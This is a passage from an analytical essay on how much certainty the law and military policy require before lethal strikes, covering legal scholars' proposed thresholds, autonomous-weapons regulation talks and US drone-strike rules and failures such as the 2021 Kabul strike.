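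The American law professor Geoffrey Corn prefers a few fixed tiers of proof, taken from US constitutional law on searches and arrests. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his proposal, attackers would need "reasonable suspicion" for obvious military targets, "probable cause" for objects that normally have a civilian use, and a "preponderance" of evidence for civilians who may be taking part in hostilities. An attack on an unconventional target outside a war zone would require something like clear and convincing proof. Of these standards, only preponderance has a widely accepted numerical meaning, more than 50 per cent. It would therefore allow an attacker to kill a man in civilian clothes on evidence that made him barely more likely than not to be a fighter.

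Adil Haque, a legal philosopher, also lets the required certainty vary with the stakes, but he sets a higher minimum, which he calls reasonable belief. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is protected, and it must be strong enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises steeply as the target's importance falls, because Haque holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one.

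His example is a soldier who sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat to anyone, the soldier needs the highest level of certainty that they are insurgents before he attacks. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, he needs the middle level. Reasonable belief is enough only if they seem about to attack a substantially larger number. A 47 per cent chance that a target is an insurgent would never be enough, because the evidence would then suggest that the target is more likely a civilian.

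No single number would fully satisfy any of these lawyers. For Schmitt and Schauss, 90 per cent would be too strict when the suspected target is a senior commander and too lenient when it is a clerk. Corn would need at least three numbers, and he would have to translate two vague standards to get them. Haque could accept a number as a floor, but it would capture only half of his test, because it reflects the balance of the evidence and not the amount. A score of 0.9 could come from a single phone record or from a month of observation, and one new fact could overturn the first score but hardly move the second. An army that wanted to follow Haque would also need a rule about how much it must know before it trusts any score.

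### When a weapon finds its own targets

Autonomous weapons make the question harder, because somebody has to set the standard before anyone knows who will meet it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper from October 2025 (reissued March 2026), begins with how these weapons work. After a person activates one, its sensors look for anything that fits a "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The user can't know in advance exactly whom or what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

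The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. They remain responsible for that judgement and can't delegate it to a machine. No recognition rate could meet this requirement by itself, because the commander of a weapon that is right 95 per cent of the time still has to account for the other 5 per cent.

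This helps to explain why the ICRC wants the weapons it would still allow to be used only away from civilians. On a stretch of sea with no civilian ships, nearly everything that resembles a warship is one, so even a crude detector has high precision. An equally crude detector might have very low precision in a town. People are even harder to classify as targets, because a soldier can surrender or collapse from his wounds in the seconds before a strike, and a civilian who was fighting can stop.

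Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the law regulates attacks, and that critics are wrong to demand perfect discrimination from a weapon. In his example, an enemy command centre in a city usually has between five and ten civilians inside. He assumes that the target is important enough to make up to 20 civilian deaths proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone would kill all the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that a commander who knows this in advance may lawfully send the drone, and must choose it over the bomb, because the law requires him to minimise civilian deaths.

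The comparison with the bomb strongly supports Wood's conclusion, because it would be perverse for the law to prefer ten dead civilians to four merely because the ten were killed by a bomb and not mistaken for soldiers. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to justify the six additional deaths.

But the argument depends on two conditions that often aren't met. First, the army must have been able to drop the bomb lawfully. If it would otherwise have done nothing, the drone adds three to five deaths and saves nobody. Second, the attack must have a target apart from the people the drone identifies. Wood can say that the commander directs the drone at a building and that the cleaners die incidentally. But if a commander sends the same drone to kill every armed man in a district, the people it identifies are themselves the targets. If it shoots a cleaner because it mistakes his mop for a weapon,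 it is hard to describe him as a bystander.

Wood would not accept a universal number either. He asks whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission, so he would tolerate mistakes at a vital command centre that he would not at a minor outpost. In wars where fighters don't wear uniforms, he thinks it will probably be impossible in practice for people or machines to tell them apart from civilians when nobody is fighting. He says forces must often hold their fire until someone commits a hostile act, a position that offers little support for killing men in their homes because of their phone records.

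Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty to verify into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law classes the target as a military objective, and picking out the individual person or object that the strike will hit. A commander who launches a weapon to search for tanks can do much of this before launch, but cannot verify a particular tank that nobody has found yet. Sari therefore concludes that commanders cannot complete the duty at the time they activate the weapon, although he takes the ICRC to be suggesting that they must.

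His conclusion also affects the proportionality rule, which assumes a lawful target. If nobody has verified the target at launch, nobody can finish weighing the civilian harm at launch either.

Sari's analysis also shows that a number can be useful evidence of a weapon's reliability. Engineers can establish in advance, for example, that nine in ten of the vehicles it marks as tanks are tanks. But the duty concerns the individual vehicle, so this average across a category is no defence if the vehicle is an excavator on a building site where the weapon performs badly.

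A similar gap exists when a person approves each target. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever score they start from. If Christo's analyst could have waited an hour and read the whole file, confirming him after three minutes was a failure to verify, and would have been even if Christo had scored ten. If one more drone pass could raise an army's confidence from 95 to 99 per cent at no risk, the army must make the pass, even if its threshold is 90.

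### Words against numbers

No single number could satisfy these positions, which may be a reason for the law to rely on words. However, it is well documented that people can take the same words to mean very different probabilities. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national intelligence estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When an official asked what this meant, Kent said he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

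These were experienced analysts who had argued over the wording together. NATO officers from different countries have less reason to expect that they mean the same thing by "reasonable certainty", which their doctrine requires. One may take it to mean 70 per cent and another 95, and they could work in the same headquarters for a year without finding out. The first would accept a 30 per cent chance that the person targeted is a civilian, and the second a 5 per cent chance.

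Using numbers would expose this disagreement but not remove it. Before the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, officials gave President Obama different estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, examines these estimates. The CIA's lead analyst was 95 per cent sure, and others were at about 80. The agency's deputy director said 60, and some sceptics put the chance at 40 per cent or lower. Obama later described the odds as 50-50.

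Friedman and Zeckhauser think he drew the wrong lesson from the spread, because disagreement among advisers does not make the odds 50-50. The plain average of 95, 80, 60 and 40 is about 69 per cent, and a president with reason to trust some advisers more than others could improve on that by giving their estimates more weight. Friedman and Zeckhauser also distinguish likelihood from confidence, meaning how far an estimate might shift with new information. Haque's requirement that evidence have enough weight suggests a similar distinction.

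Even if the advisers' percentages were partly guesswork, they were more useful to Obama than words would have been. The advisers at 95, 80 and 60 per cent could all have written "probably", and he would not have known that the last was eight times as doubtful as the first. The choice of method mattered too. Soldiers who enter a house can look at the man before they shoot, which is impossible with a bomb, so a 60 per cent chance might justify sending them in but not bombing the compound.

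Unlike those estimates, targeting scores can be checked for calibration, because a system that scores thousands of people produces a record that its owners can test, at least where they later learn the truth. The 95 per cent estimate that bin Laden was in the compound could not be tested this way because it concerned a single case. The argument for a numerical threshold is therefore stronger for scores than for most human hunches, and an army that already uses scores gains nothing by stating its threshold in words.

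People who agree about probabilities may still disagree about values. Daniel Statman and colleagues tested this in *Unreliable Protection* (2020) by giving military officers and academic experts hypothetical attacks and asking how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to achieve the military aim. The answers varied widely, even though everyone had the same facts. They doubt that the law's usual standard, the judgement of a reasonable commander, can reliably protect civilians if reasonable experts disagree this much.

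Their experiment concerned proportionality, but answers would probably also vary if people were asked how sure a commander must be before attacking. That variation makes a fixed number attractive, because it would at least treat similar civilians alike. But somebody would still have to justify choosing that number over the others.

The American constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe made the best-known case against setting a number in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), which opposed attempts to quantify proof in criminal trials. He feared that figures would lead jurors to neglect evidence that is hard to quantify, such as a witness's motive to lie. He also thought that telling juries to convict at 95 per cent would be worse than convicting some innocent people by mistake, as every justice system does. In his view, a society that did this would be announcing in advance how many wrongful convictions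 it was prepared to accept, and its jurors would convict while acknowledging a specific doubt.

Tribe's first worry transfers easily to targeting. An analyst may suspect that "launching soon" refers to a shop, but he can't put a figure on the suspicion, while the seven on his screen looks solid. His second worry transfers less well. Courts can afford to insist on the language of certainty because they can acquit, and an acquittal rarely gets anybody killed within the hour. Armies already plan openly for civilian deaths and write down how many they expect. If a headquarters strikes at 90 per cent, declining to say so spares the officers some discomfort and does nothing for the one person in ten. (Whether stating the figure makes such deaths easier to accept is a separate question, which belongs with the arguments about dignity.)

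### A minimum or a permission?

Much of the resistance to a number comes from confusing a minimum condition with a permission. The rule "Do not strike below 0.95" sets a minimum and is compatible with the law on doubt. "Strike at 0.95 or above" is a permission and conflicts with that law, because a high probability that someone is a fighter answers only one of the questions an attacker must ask. A soldier may be 99 per cent sure that a man belongs to the enemy's army, but shooting him is a crime if he has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. The attacker must also ask whether the strike might kill a family next door and whether there is a feasible way to make certain of the target.

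An army could set a minimum and still vary its standard above it, for example by forbidding all planned strikes on people below 0.95 and demanding more for a clerk than for a rocket crew. This would rule out some strikes on important targets that Schmitt and Schauss would allow, but an army may be stricter than the law because the law never obliges it to attack. Armies already set stricter standards in words rather than numbers. Schmitt and Schauss note that rules of engagement sometimes use "positive identification" to require more than the law does, and the American "near certainty" standard was also a policy. Schmitt and Schauss object that "positive" wrongly suggests a fixed legal line. Their objection is fair as a point about the law, but it is not a reason to avoid a fixed line in policy.

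A minimum of this kind makes sense for planned strikes, in which a headquarters has a score, some time and the option of waiting. It would not suit a patrol that sees someone raise what looks like a rifle, because the patrol cannot consult a calibrated score. Soldiers would abandon a rule that forbade them to defend themselves when the score was below 0.95 the first time they were ambushed.

The greater danger is that people come to treat a minimum score as permission to strike. In Christo's town, seven was officially only a minimum, since an analyst still had to confirm each target. But if analysts confirm nearly everyone, and their commanders ask about the number of targets and never about the rejections, a score of seven is in practice enough to make someone a target. An army can check for this by counting how many people above the threshold its analysts reject. A rejection rate close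 to zero means either that the scores are very accurate or that the review has stopped working, and the army should find out which.

The law probably should not set the minimum as a single figure. A score of 0.9 from one system can mean something different from 0.9 from another, and an army could meet a legal threshold by changing its scale. Governments would have to agree on what the number measures, which population it covers, and whose records are used to check it, and the army that carried out the strike would hold the evidence. A more useful rule would require any army that scores people to choose a minimum, write it down, and test whether scores near it mean what its officers think they mean. This rule would suit lawyers who think the required certainty varies, because they could still argue for more than the minimum. It would also give investigators a standard to hold the army to.

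### Banning weapons that target people

Some governments and campaigners want to ban one class of weapon outright, so that no score would be high enough to permit its use. The ICRC proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, along with those whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and situation of use. The coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

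A ban has the practical advantage that nobody needs to measure precision during a war. An inspector would look at what a weapon does, and its owner could not defend it with a favourable test result. But if, as in Wood's command centre example, an anti-personnel drone really would kill four civilians where the lawful alternative kills ten, a ban forbids the better option. How often that happens is an empirical question that a single hypothetical can't answer. Supporters of a ban also have to consider the many cases in which a cheap drone would enable a strike that no army would have carried out with a bomb.

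Neither proposal would cover most of the thresholds described so far. The ICRC's paper expressly leaves out decision-support systems, so it would not protect a man like Christo, whom software scores and an analyst approves as a target. Sari reports that the draft text governments were negotiating in June 2026 similarly excluded systems when the personnel behind an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". A commander might argue that a list of everybody above a certain score is a specific group, and that a drone attacking the people on it therefore falls outside the text.

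The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft good enough to start negotiating from. A year later 76 did, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

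The experts adopted a final report on 5 September 2026. It affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those references were the obvious places to attach a duty to test a threshold. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Russia and the United States favour national guidelines over binding international rules, and that the United States wanted flexibility in the passages on human judgement.

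The Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, was supposed to decide what came next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the week. The proposal failed. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

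Governments settled on two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, and urged governments to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Those states cannot bind the ones that object, several of which are among the most likely to build such weapons.

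## How did thresholds work in the American drone campaigns?

From 2013, American rules for drone strikes outside recognised war zones required "near certainty" that no civilians would be harmed. Later presidents kept, qualified and restored this standard. The protection it gave depended on who was counted as a civilian and whether the rule applied to a given strike.

### Attacking people without knowing their names

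In a "personality strike", the CIA or the military attacks someone they have identified by name. In a "signature strike", they attack people whose behaviour fits a pattern that analysts associate with militants, such as training with weapons at a remote compound. The CIA came to rely on signature strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008, under George W. Bush, and continued them under Barack Obama.

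The law doesn't require an army to know the names of the enemies it targets. Soldiers in a conventional war identify enemies by their uniforms, and a drone crew that watches men fire mortars at an American base has good evidence that they are fighters. Weaker signatures are harder to interpret. In 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the New York Times reported a joke among officials that when the CIA saw "three guys doing jumping jacks", it thought it had found a terrorist training camp. Sceptics in the government also pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers.

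A pattern is useful only if it is much more common among militants than among everyone else. Suppose 90 per cent of the militants in a valley carry rifles, and so do 60 per cent of the other men. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5. If one man in 20 is a militant, seeing a man with a rifle raises the chance that he is a militant from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. Analysts would need several such signs, and signs that tend to occur together add less evidence than they seem to, as with SKYNET, the NSA's programme for finding couriers.

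Becker and Shane also reported, citing several unnamed administration officials, that the government in effect counted all men of military age killed in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Officials defended this by saying that people found with a senior al-Qaeda operative were probably "up to no good". In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence denied that the government deemed all military-aged men near a target to be combatants. The two accounts may describe different years, or one may describe a habit and the other a formal rule.

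If the 2012 account is right, the practice would have kept the government from seeing its own mistakes. Suppose a strike kills ten men, of whom six are fighters and four are neighbours. Investigators find evidence that one of the neighbours was a civilian. They record nine combatants and one civilian, which makes the strike look 90 per cent precise when the true figure is 60. Anyone who used such records to judge the signatures would conclude that they were reliable.

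According to leaked military documents that The Intercept published as *The Drone Papers* in 2015, American special operations strikes in north-eastern Afghanistan killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013, of whom 35 were the intended targets. The military labelled the others "enemy killed in action", and The Intercept's unnamed source said the military kept that label unless evidence emerged to disprove it. Many of them may have been fighters, since commanders often travel with their men, but a default label can't show how many.

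### The two tests of 2013

On 22 May 2013, Obama approved stricter rules, the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), usually called the Presidential Policy Guidance. In a speech the next day, he called near certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured "the highest standard we can set". The rules stayed secret until an ACLU lawsuit forced the government to release a redacted copy in 2016.

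Under the 2013 rules, except in "extraordinary circumstances", officials could strike a named person only if they had near certainty that this person was the lawful target and was at the place they meant to hit. They also needed near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The Pentagon's written answer to Charlie Savage mentioned only bystanders, not identity. If near certainty meant 95 per cent for each requirement, and the errors were independent, about one strike in ten would still hit the wrong person or place, or harm non-combatants.

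The first test was looser for unnamed targets. Officials needed near certainty that "a lawful terrorist target" was present, but they didn't need to know who it was. An agency also had to list the types of target it wanted to attack and explain why it needed to go beyond named individuals. The unredacted examples are vehicle bombs and stores of explosives, so the public text doesn't show how far the rules allowed signature strikes on groups of men.

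The second test depended on the first, because the guidance defined non-combatants as people whom the law of armed conflict protects from attack. That definition excluded anyone who was taking a direct part in the fighting, or who was targetable as part of an enemy force or in self-defence. If analysts wrongly classed five men at a compound as fighters, that mistake would let the strike pass both tests, because the analysts could be nearly certain that it would kill no non-combatants.

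Several procedures pushed officials to look for such mistakes. An agency that wanted to kill a named person had to prepare a profile that noted gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. Senior officials then had to consider credible information that cast doubt on the case, and find that capture was not feasible and that the target posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. Some of these requirements were older. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, when commanders needed two independent forms of intelligence, no contradictory intelligence and approval from seven decision-makers, any of whom could stop the strike.

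The guidance did not apply in "areas of active hostilities", and the president could approve exceptions elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2015, citing unnamed officials, that Obama had secretly waived the requirement of an imminent threat for CIA strikes in Pakistan.

### What later presidents changed

Donald Trump replaced the guidance with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). These rules still required near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed. The wording on the target's presence is partly redacted, but the ACLU says the new rules loosened that test. Under Obama the target himself had to pose a continuing, imminent threat, but under Trump it was enough that his organisation posed one or was engaged in hostilities against the United States.

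Agencies could propose exceptions in their plans for individual countries. The Biden administration reviewed these plans in 2021. According to Common Dreams (2021), officials told the New York Times that the plans often kept the "near certainty" standard for women and children but allowed "reasonable certainty" for civilian men.

As an illustration, reasonable certainty could mean 80 per cent. If analysts give each of five men near a target an independent 80 per cent chance of being a fighter, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one is a civilian. An officer who needed near certainty would have to call off the strike, but one who needed reasonable certainty about each man could go ahead.

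When analysts estimate that a man is 80 per cent likely to be a fighter, they will already have taken into account that men are likelier than women or children to be fighters. If their superiors then use the same fact to justify demanding less certainty for men, they count his sex against him twice.

Joe Biden brought back the uniform standard in October 2022 with the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. The president had to approve each named target. Operators needed near certainty that the person belonged to a group covered by an approved plan, and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. Signature strikes, like any strike on someone who was not an approved, identified individual, had to be justified as exceptions and needed a "variance", which the president could grant case by case or in advance for a whole country.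 *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums* (Kokotakis, 2023) reports that the rules covered every country except Iraq and Syria.

They did not cover self-defence, however, including the defence of foreign partners under attack. The ACLU objected to this gap, which was large in countries such as Somalia, where American forces supported local troops against the militant group al-Shabaab. Just Security noted that nobody outside the government knew what near certainty meant in practice, and that a recent strike in Somalia under that standard had reportedly caused a casualty planners did not anticipate.

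In February 2025 Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to attack. A senior defense official told CBS News that the "lower threshold required to strike" could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of mistakes and civilian deaths. Hegseth confirmed the CBS report. Air Force Times (2025) reported that high-ranking officers no longer needed White House approval to strike a target that already had an official terrorist designation.

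Neither report says whether the directive kept the phrase "near certainty". Even if it did, the practical standard may have fallen, because a commander who can decide alone no longer has to persuade officials who don't share his mission. But military leaders had complained that White House approval took so long that targets escaped. A year later, at the start of the war with Iran, Hegseth spoke of "stupid rules of engagement", according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

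### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the American military killed 11 people on a speedboat from Venezuela that it said was carrying drugs. By 30 November 2026 it had killed at least 246 people in such attacks in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the first strike, told senators that the campaign drew on 25 years of "persona targeting", meaning strikes on people.

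Officials have described the standard of identification differently in public and in private. In December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said that "our intelligence absolutely confirms who these people are," according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025). But Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said after a classified briefing that officials had told her they did not need to identify the individuals on a boat, only to show a connection to a "designated terrorist organization" or an affiliate. The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* quotes her as saying the connection could be "as much as three hops away."

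If a gang member has 40 contacts, and each person reached in the first two hops adds 40 more, three hops take in up to 65,640 people. Overlapping contacts would reduce the number, but in a small fishing town three hops might include nearly every adult. Jacobs did not say what kind of contact counts. In The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026), two officials who attended later briefings said they had the impression that little more than a conversation with a member might be enough.

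That would explain how both descriptions could be sincere. Bradley reportedly told lawmakers that all 11 people on the first boat were on an internal target list. In later briefings, the Pentagon described one of them as a member of a designated group and the other ten as affiliates, according to the same two officials. An officer can be certain that a man meets a broad definition of "affiliate" without knowing his name or what he was doing on the boat.

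Analysts can also be certain about a boat without knowing much about each person aboard. Smuggling boats of this kind usually carry a crew of two or three. If the first boat did carry drugs, with three smugglers and eight passengers, analysts could have been 100 per cent sure about the boat and right about only 27 per cent of the people on it. Rear Admiral Brian Bennett, a special operations officer on the Joint Staff, was asked at a briefing whether some of the dead might have been victims of human trafficking. "They could be," he replied, according to two people who were there. Southern Command, which runs the campaign, maintains that everyone killed was an affiliated member of a designated group and was transporting illicit material.

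Most of the briefed officials who spoke to The Intercept believed that the boats were involved in some kind of trafficking. The little that reporters have learned about the dead partly supports this view. *Killing Spree* (2026), by WOLA, a group that campaigns for human rights in Latin America, collects this reporting. The Associated Press interviewed people who knew nine of the dead men, all from the Venezuelan town of Güiria, and found that most were crewing a smuggling boat for the first or second time, for at least $500 a trip, and that one was a local crime boss. Other victims, such as two Trinidadians who had told their wives they were coming home from work in Venezuela, may have had no part in the trade.

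Senator Tim Kaine, who read the files on about 46 strikes, said that the targeting criteria did not include the presence of narcotics on a boat. He saw a "profound mismatch" between the strikes and the assumptions of the classified legal opinion behind them, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon’s internal watchdog to probe US attacks on boats in the Caribbean*. That opinion treats drugs as a lawful target because they fund cartels that the administration says it is at war with. Many legal scholars deny that there is a war. If they are right, the crews are civilians suspected of a crime, and no degree of certainty that they were smuggling would make it lawful to kill them.

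The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the military followed its six-phase targeting cycle in its boat strikes in Latin America, but will not consider whether the strikes were legal (Associated Press, *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America*, 2026).

### Estimating deaths and deciding who approves them

The near-certainty rules don't govern conventional air campaigns, in which planners expect to kill some civilians and estimate how many. The Joint Staff's method has five levels. Planners first check whether the target is valid and whether there are civilian buildings nearby. If there are any, they work through the choice of weapon, fuse and angle of approach to find a way to keep those buildings outside the danger area. If they find one, they rate the risk as low and stop. They estimate the number of people likely to be killed or injured only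 at the fifth level, using tables of how many people usually occupy each type of building by day and by night.

In a hypothetical strike on a weapons store beside a block of flats, the tables put 40 people in the exposed part of the block by day and 80 at night. A casualty factor of 0.25 gives estimates of 10 and 20 casualties. If the casualty allowance is 15, the local commander may approve the strike by day but must ask a superior at night. He might therefore choose to strike by day, which would probably save lives. He might also be tempted to use a lower figure for the number of residents. The law still requires him to ask whether the military gain justifies the expected deaths, even if they fall below the allowance.

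During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that July. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved all of them. His review therefore did little to restrain the commanders, although they may have submitted only their strongest cases because they knew he would see them.

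*Off Target* (2003), a Human Rights Watch report, found a different weakness. It counted 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders, which killed dozens of civilians but none of the intended targets. The military had often located the leaders through their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within a radius of about 100 metres, and in a city that area can contain many houses. Planners had carefully estimated how many neighbours a bomb would kill, but the gain meant to justify those deaths depended on a much less reliable guess about which house to hit.

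The number of expected civilian deaths the US military allowed in a strike against Islamic State began close to zero and rose. USA Today reported in April 2016, citing unnamed military officials, that the Pentagon had approved several strikes since the previous autumn that were expected to kill up to ten civilians. The permitted number varied with the place, the time and the value of the target. In January 2016 the military bombed a building in Mosul where Islamic State stored cash. CNN reported that commanders had been willing to consider up to 50 civilian casualties because of the target's importance, and that early assessments put the number killed at five to seven.

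A higher allowance moves decisions down to officers who have less time for each case and more reason to want the strike, even if planners don't intend to use all of it. It also changes which cases need a written argument. A commander with an allowance of zero has to explain to a superior why a family should die, but with an allowance of ten he can approve the same strike without that explanation.

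### The hostages in Pakistan

In January 2015 the CIA attacked a compound near Pakistan's border with Afghanistan. The strike killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, the American aid contractor Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto.

Obama announced their deaths in April. He said hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe that this was an al-Qaeda compound, that no civilians were present and that capture was not possible. His spokesman, Josh Earnest, said the officials had reached near certainty. They were right that al-Qaeda was using the compound, but they did not know exactly who was inside. They learned only later that the strike had also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American who had become an al-Qaeda leader. Press accounts citing unnamed officials said that surveillance had shown four men at the compound and that people removed six bodies after the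 strike.

Hundreds of hours of drone video without a glimpse of a civilian were weak evidence that no hostages were present. Hostage-takers keep their prisoners indoors, so the video would have looked much the same either way. Another hundred hours would have made the analysts more confident but no more likely to be right. To justify near certainty, they needed a method that could have detected a hidden prisoner, such as an informant inside.

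Obama took responsibility, apologised and ordered a full review. He said the initial assessment was that the operation had been "fully consistent" with the guidelines. The government does not appear to have published the full review. If the initial assessment was correct, officials can follow a strict standard and still kill the people it is supposed to protect, because the standard governs how sure they must be but does not correct their false assumptions.

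### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021 an Islamic State bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the evacuation. Three days later, American forces had intelligence warning of another attack and were looking for a white Toyota Corolla, among other things. A drone crew followed one around the city for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The crew saw him stop at a building that analysts associated with Islamic State, and watched men load what seemed to be explosives but were probably water containers. When he reached home, a missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

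The military first said it had prevented an imminent attack, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". After a New York Times investigation discredited that account, General Kenneth McKenzie, the regional commander, admitted on 17 September that the strike was a "tragic mistake". He said the crew had acted on reasonable certainty. Commanders had not applied the stricter standard because they regarded the strike as self-defence against an imminent threat.

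White Corollas are extremely common in Kabul, so the car was weak evidence. The series of apparently suspicious acts that followed persuaded the analysts. Suppose the odds against Ahmadi being a bomber began at 100 to 1, and each of seven observations doubled the odds that he was one. He would then be more likely than not to be a bomber. But an act doubles the odds only if a bomber is twice as likely as an aid worker to do it, and aid workers also visit offices and load containers. If the analysts found each act suspicious because they already suspected him, the odds against remained 100 to 1.

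The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and reached a similar conclusion in November 2021. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. He thought the child was easy to miss in real time, though visible to someone who was looking. He recommended measures against confirmation bias, better information sharing and a review of how crews check for civilians.

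A near-certainty rule might have made the crew wait, giving them the time they most needed. But they believed that waiting could lead to many deaths at the airport, which is why the lower standard existed. The greater harm from missing a bomber could justify acting on a lower probability only if the estimate was sound. Urgency both lowered the threshold and gave the analysts less chance to discover that their estimate was wrong.

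### Did strict wording save lives?

In July 2016, the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians, and acknowledged that non-governmental estimates ran from more than 200 to slightly more than 900. The official figures amount to one civilian death for every four to seven strikes, while the highest outside estimate amounts to nearly two deaths per strike. The government argued that it had intelligence the outside groups lacked, and that militants spread false reports. Those groups relied on local witnesses and press reports, which can be wrong but sometimes identify civilians whom drone operators recorded as fighters.

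For 2016, when the near-certainty rules had been in force for more than two years, the government reported 53 strikes and one civilian death. If that is right, at least 52 of the 53 strikes (98 per cent) killed no civilians, which is about what a near-certainty standard should achieve. But the figure leaves out injuries and depends on the same disputed definition of a combatant.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, counted civilian deaths without relying on the government's labels. In Pakistan it recorded 128 strikes and 89 to 197 civilian deaths in 2010, then 50 strikes and 13 to 63 civilian deaths in 2012. It recorded 27 strikes and at most four civilian deaths in 2013, and 25 strikes and at most two civilian deaths in 2014. Civilian deaths per strike fell sharply around the time of the new rules, but the decline began before Obama approved them. Officials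 may already have been applying something like near certainty. They were also launching far fewer strikes, which left more surveillance time for each.

The evidence from Yemen is less reassuring. In December 2013, seven months after the rules took effect, an American drone attacked a wedding procession near the town of Rada and killed 12 men. Officials said the dead were militants, but Human Rights Watch concluded in 2014 that some, and possibly all, were civilians. Nobody can determine whether the strike met the standard without establishing who the men were.

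Unlike the near-certainty standard, the rules for the war against Islamic State allowed civilian deaths. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal examined the sites of 103 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq for the New York Times Magazine in 2017 and found that one in five had killed civilians. The coalition's figures implied one in 157. For the whole war in Iraq and Syria, the coalition acknowledges about 1,400 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimates at least 8,000. These figures are far worse than the official record for strikes under near certainty. But the coalition was bombing crowded cities in support of ground troops, so the wording of the rules can't explain the whole difference.

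The 2013 rules probably helped, mainly because they made officials wait, look for contrary evidence and defend a case to colleagues. The exact wording of the threshold mattered less where an exception applied or where analysts shared a false belief. The effects of later changes are harder to test because in March 2019 Trump revoked the order that required an annual public count covering both the CIA and the military. There is therefore no comparable official series for the period after agencies were allowed to strike with less certainty about men.

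## What did air defence and other automatic weapons show earlier?

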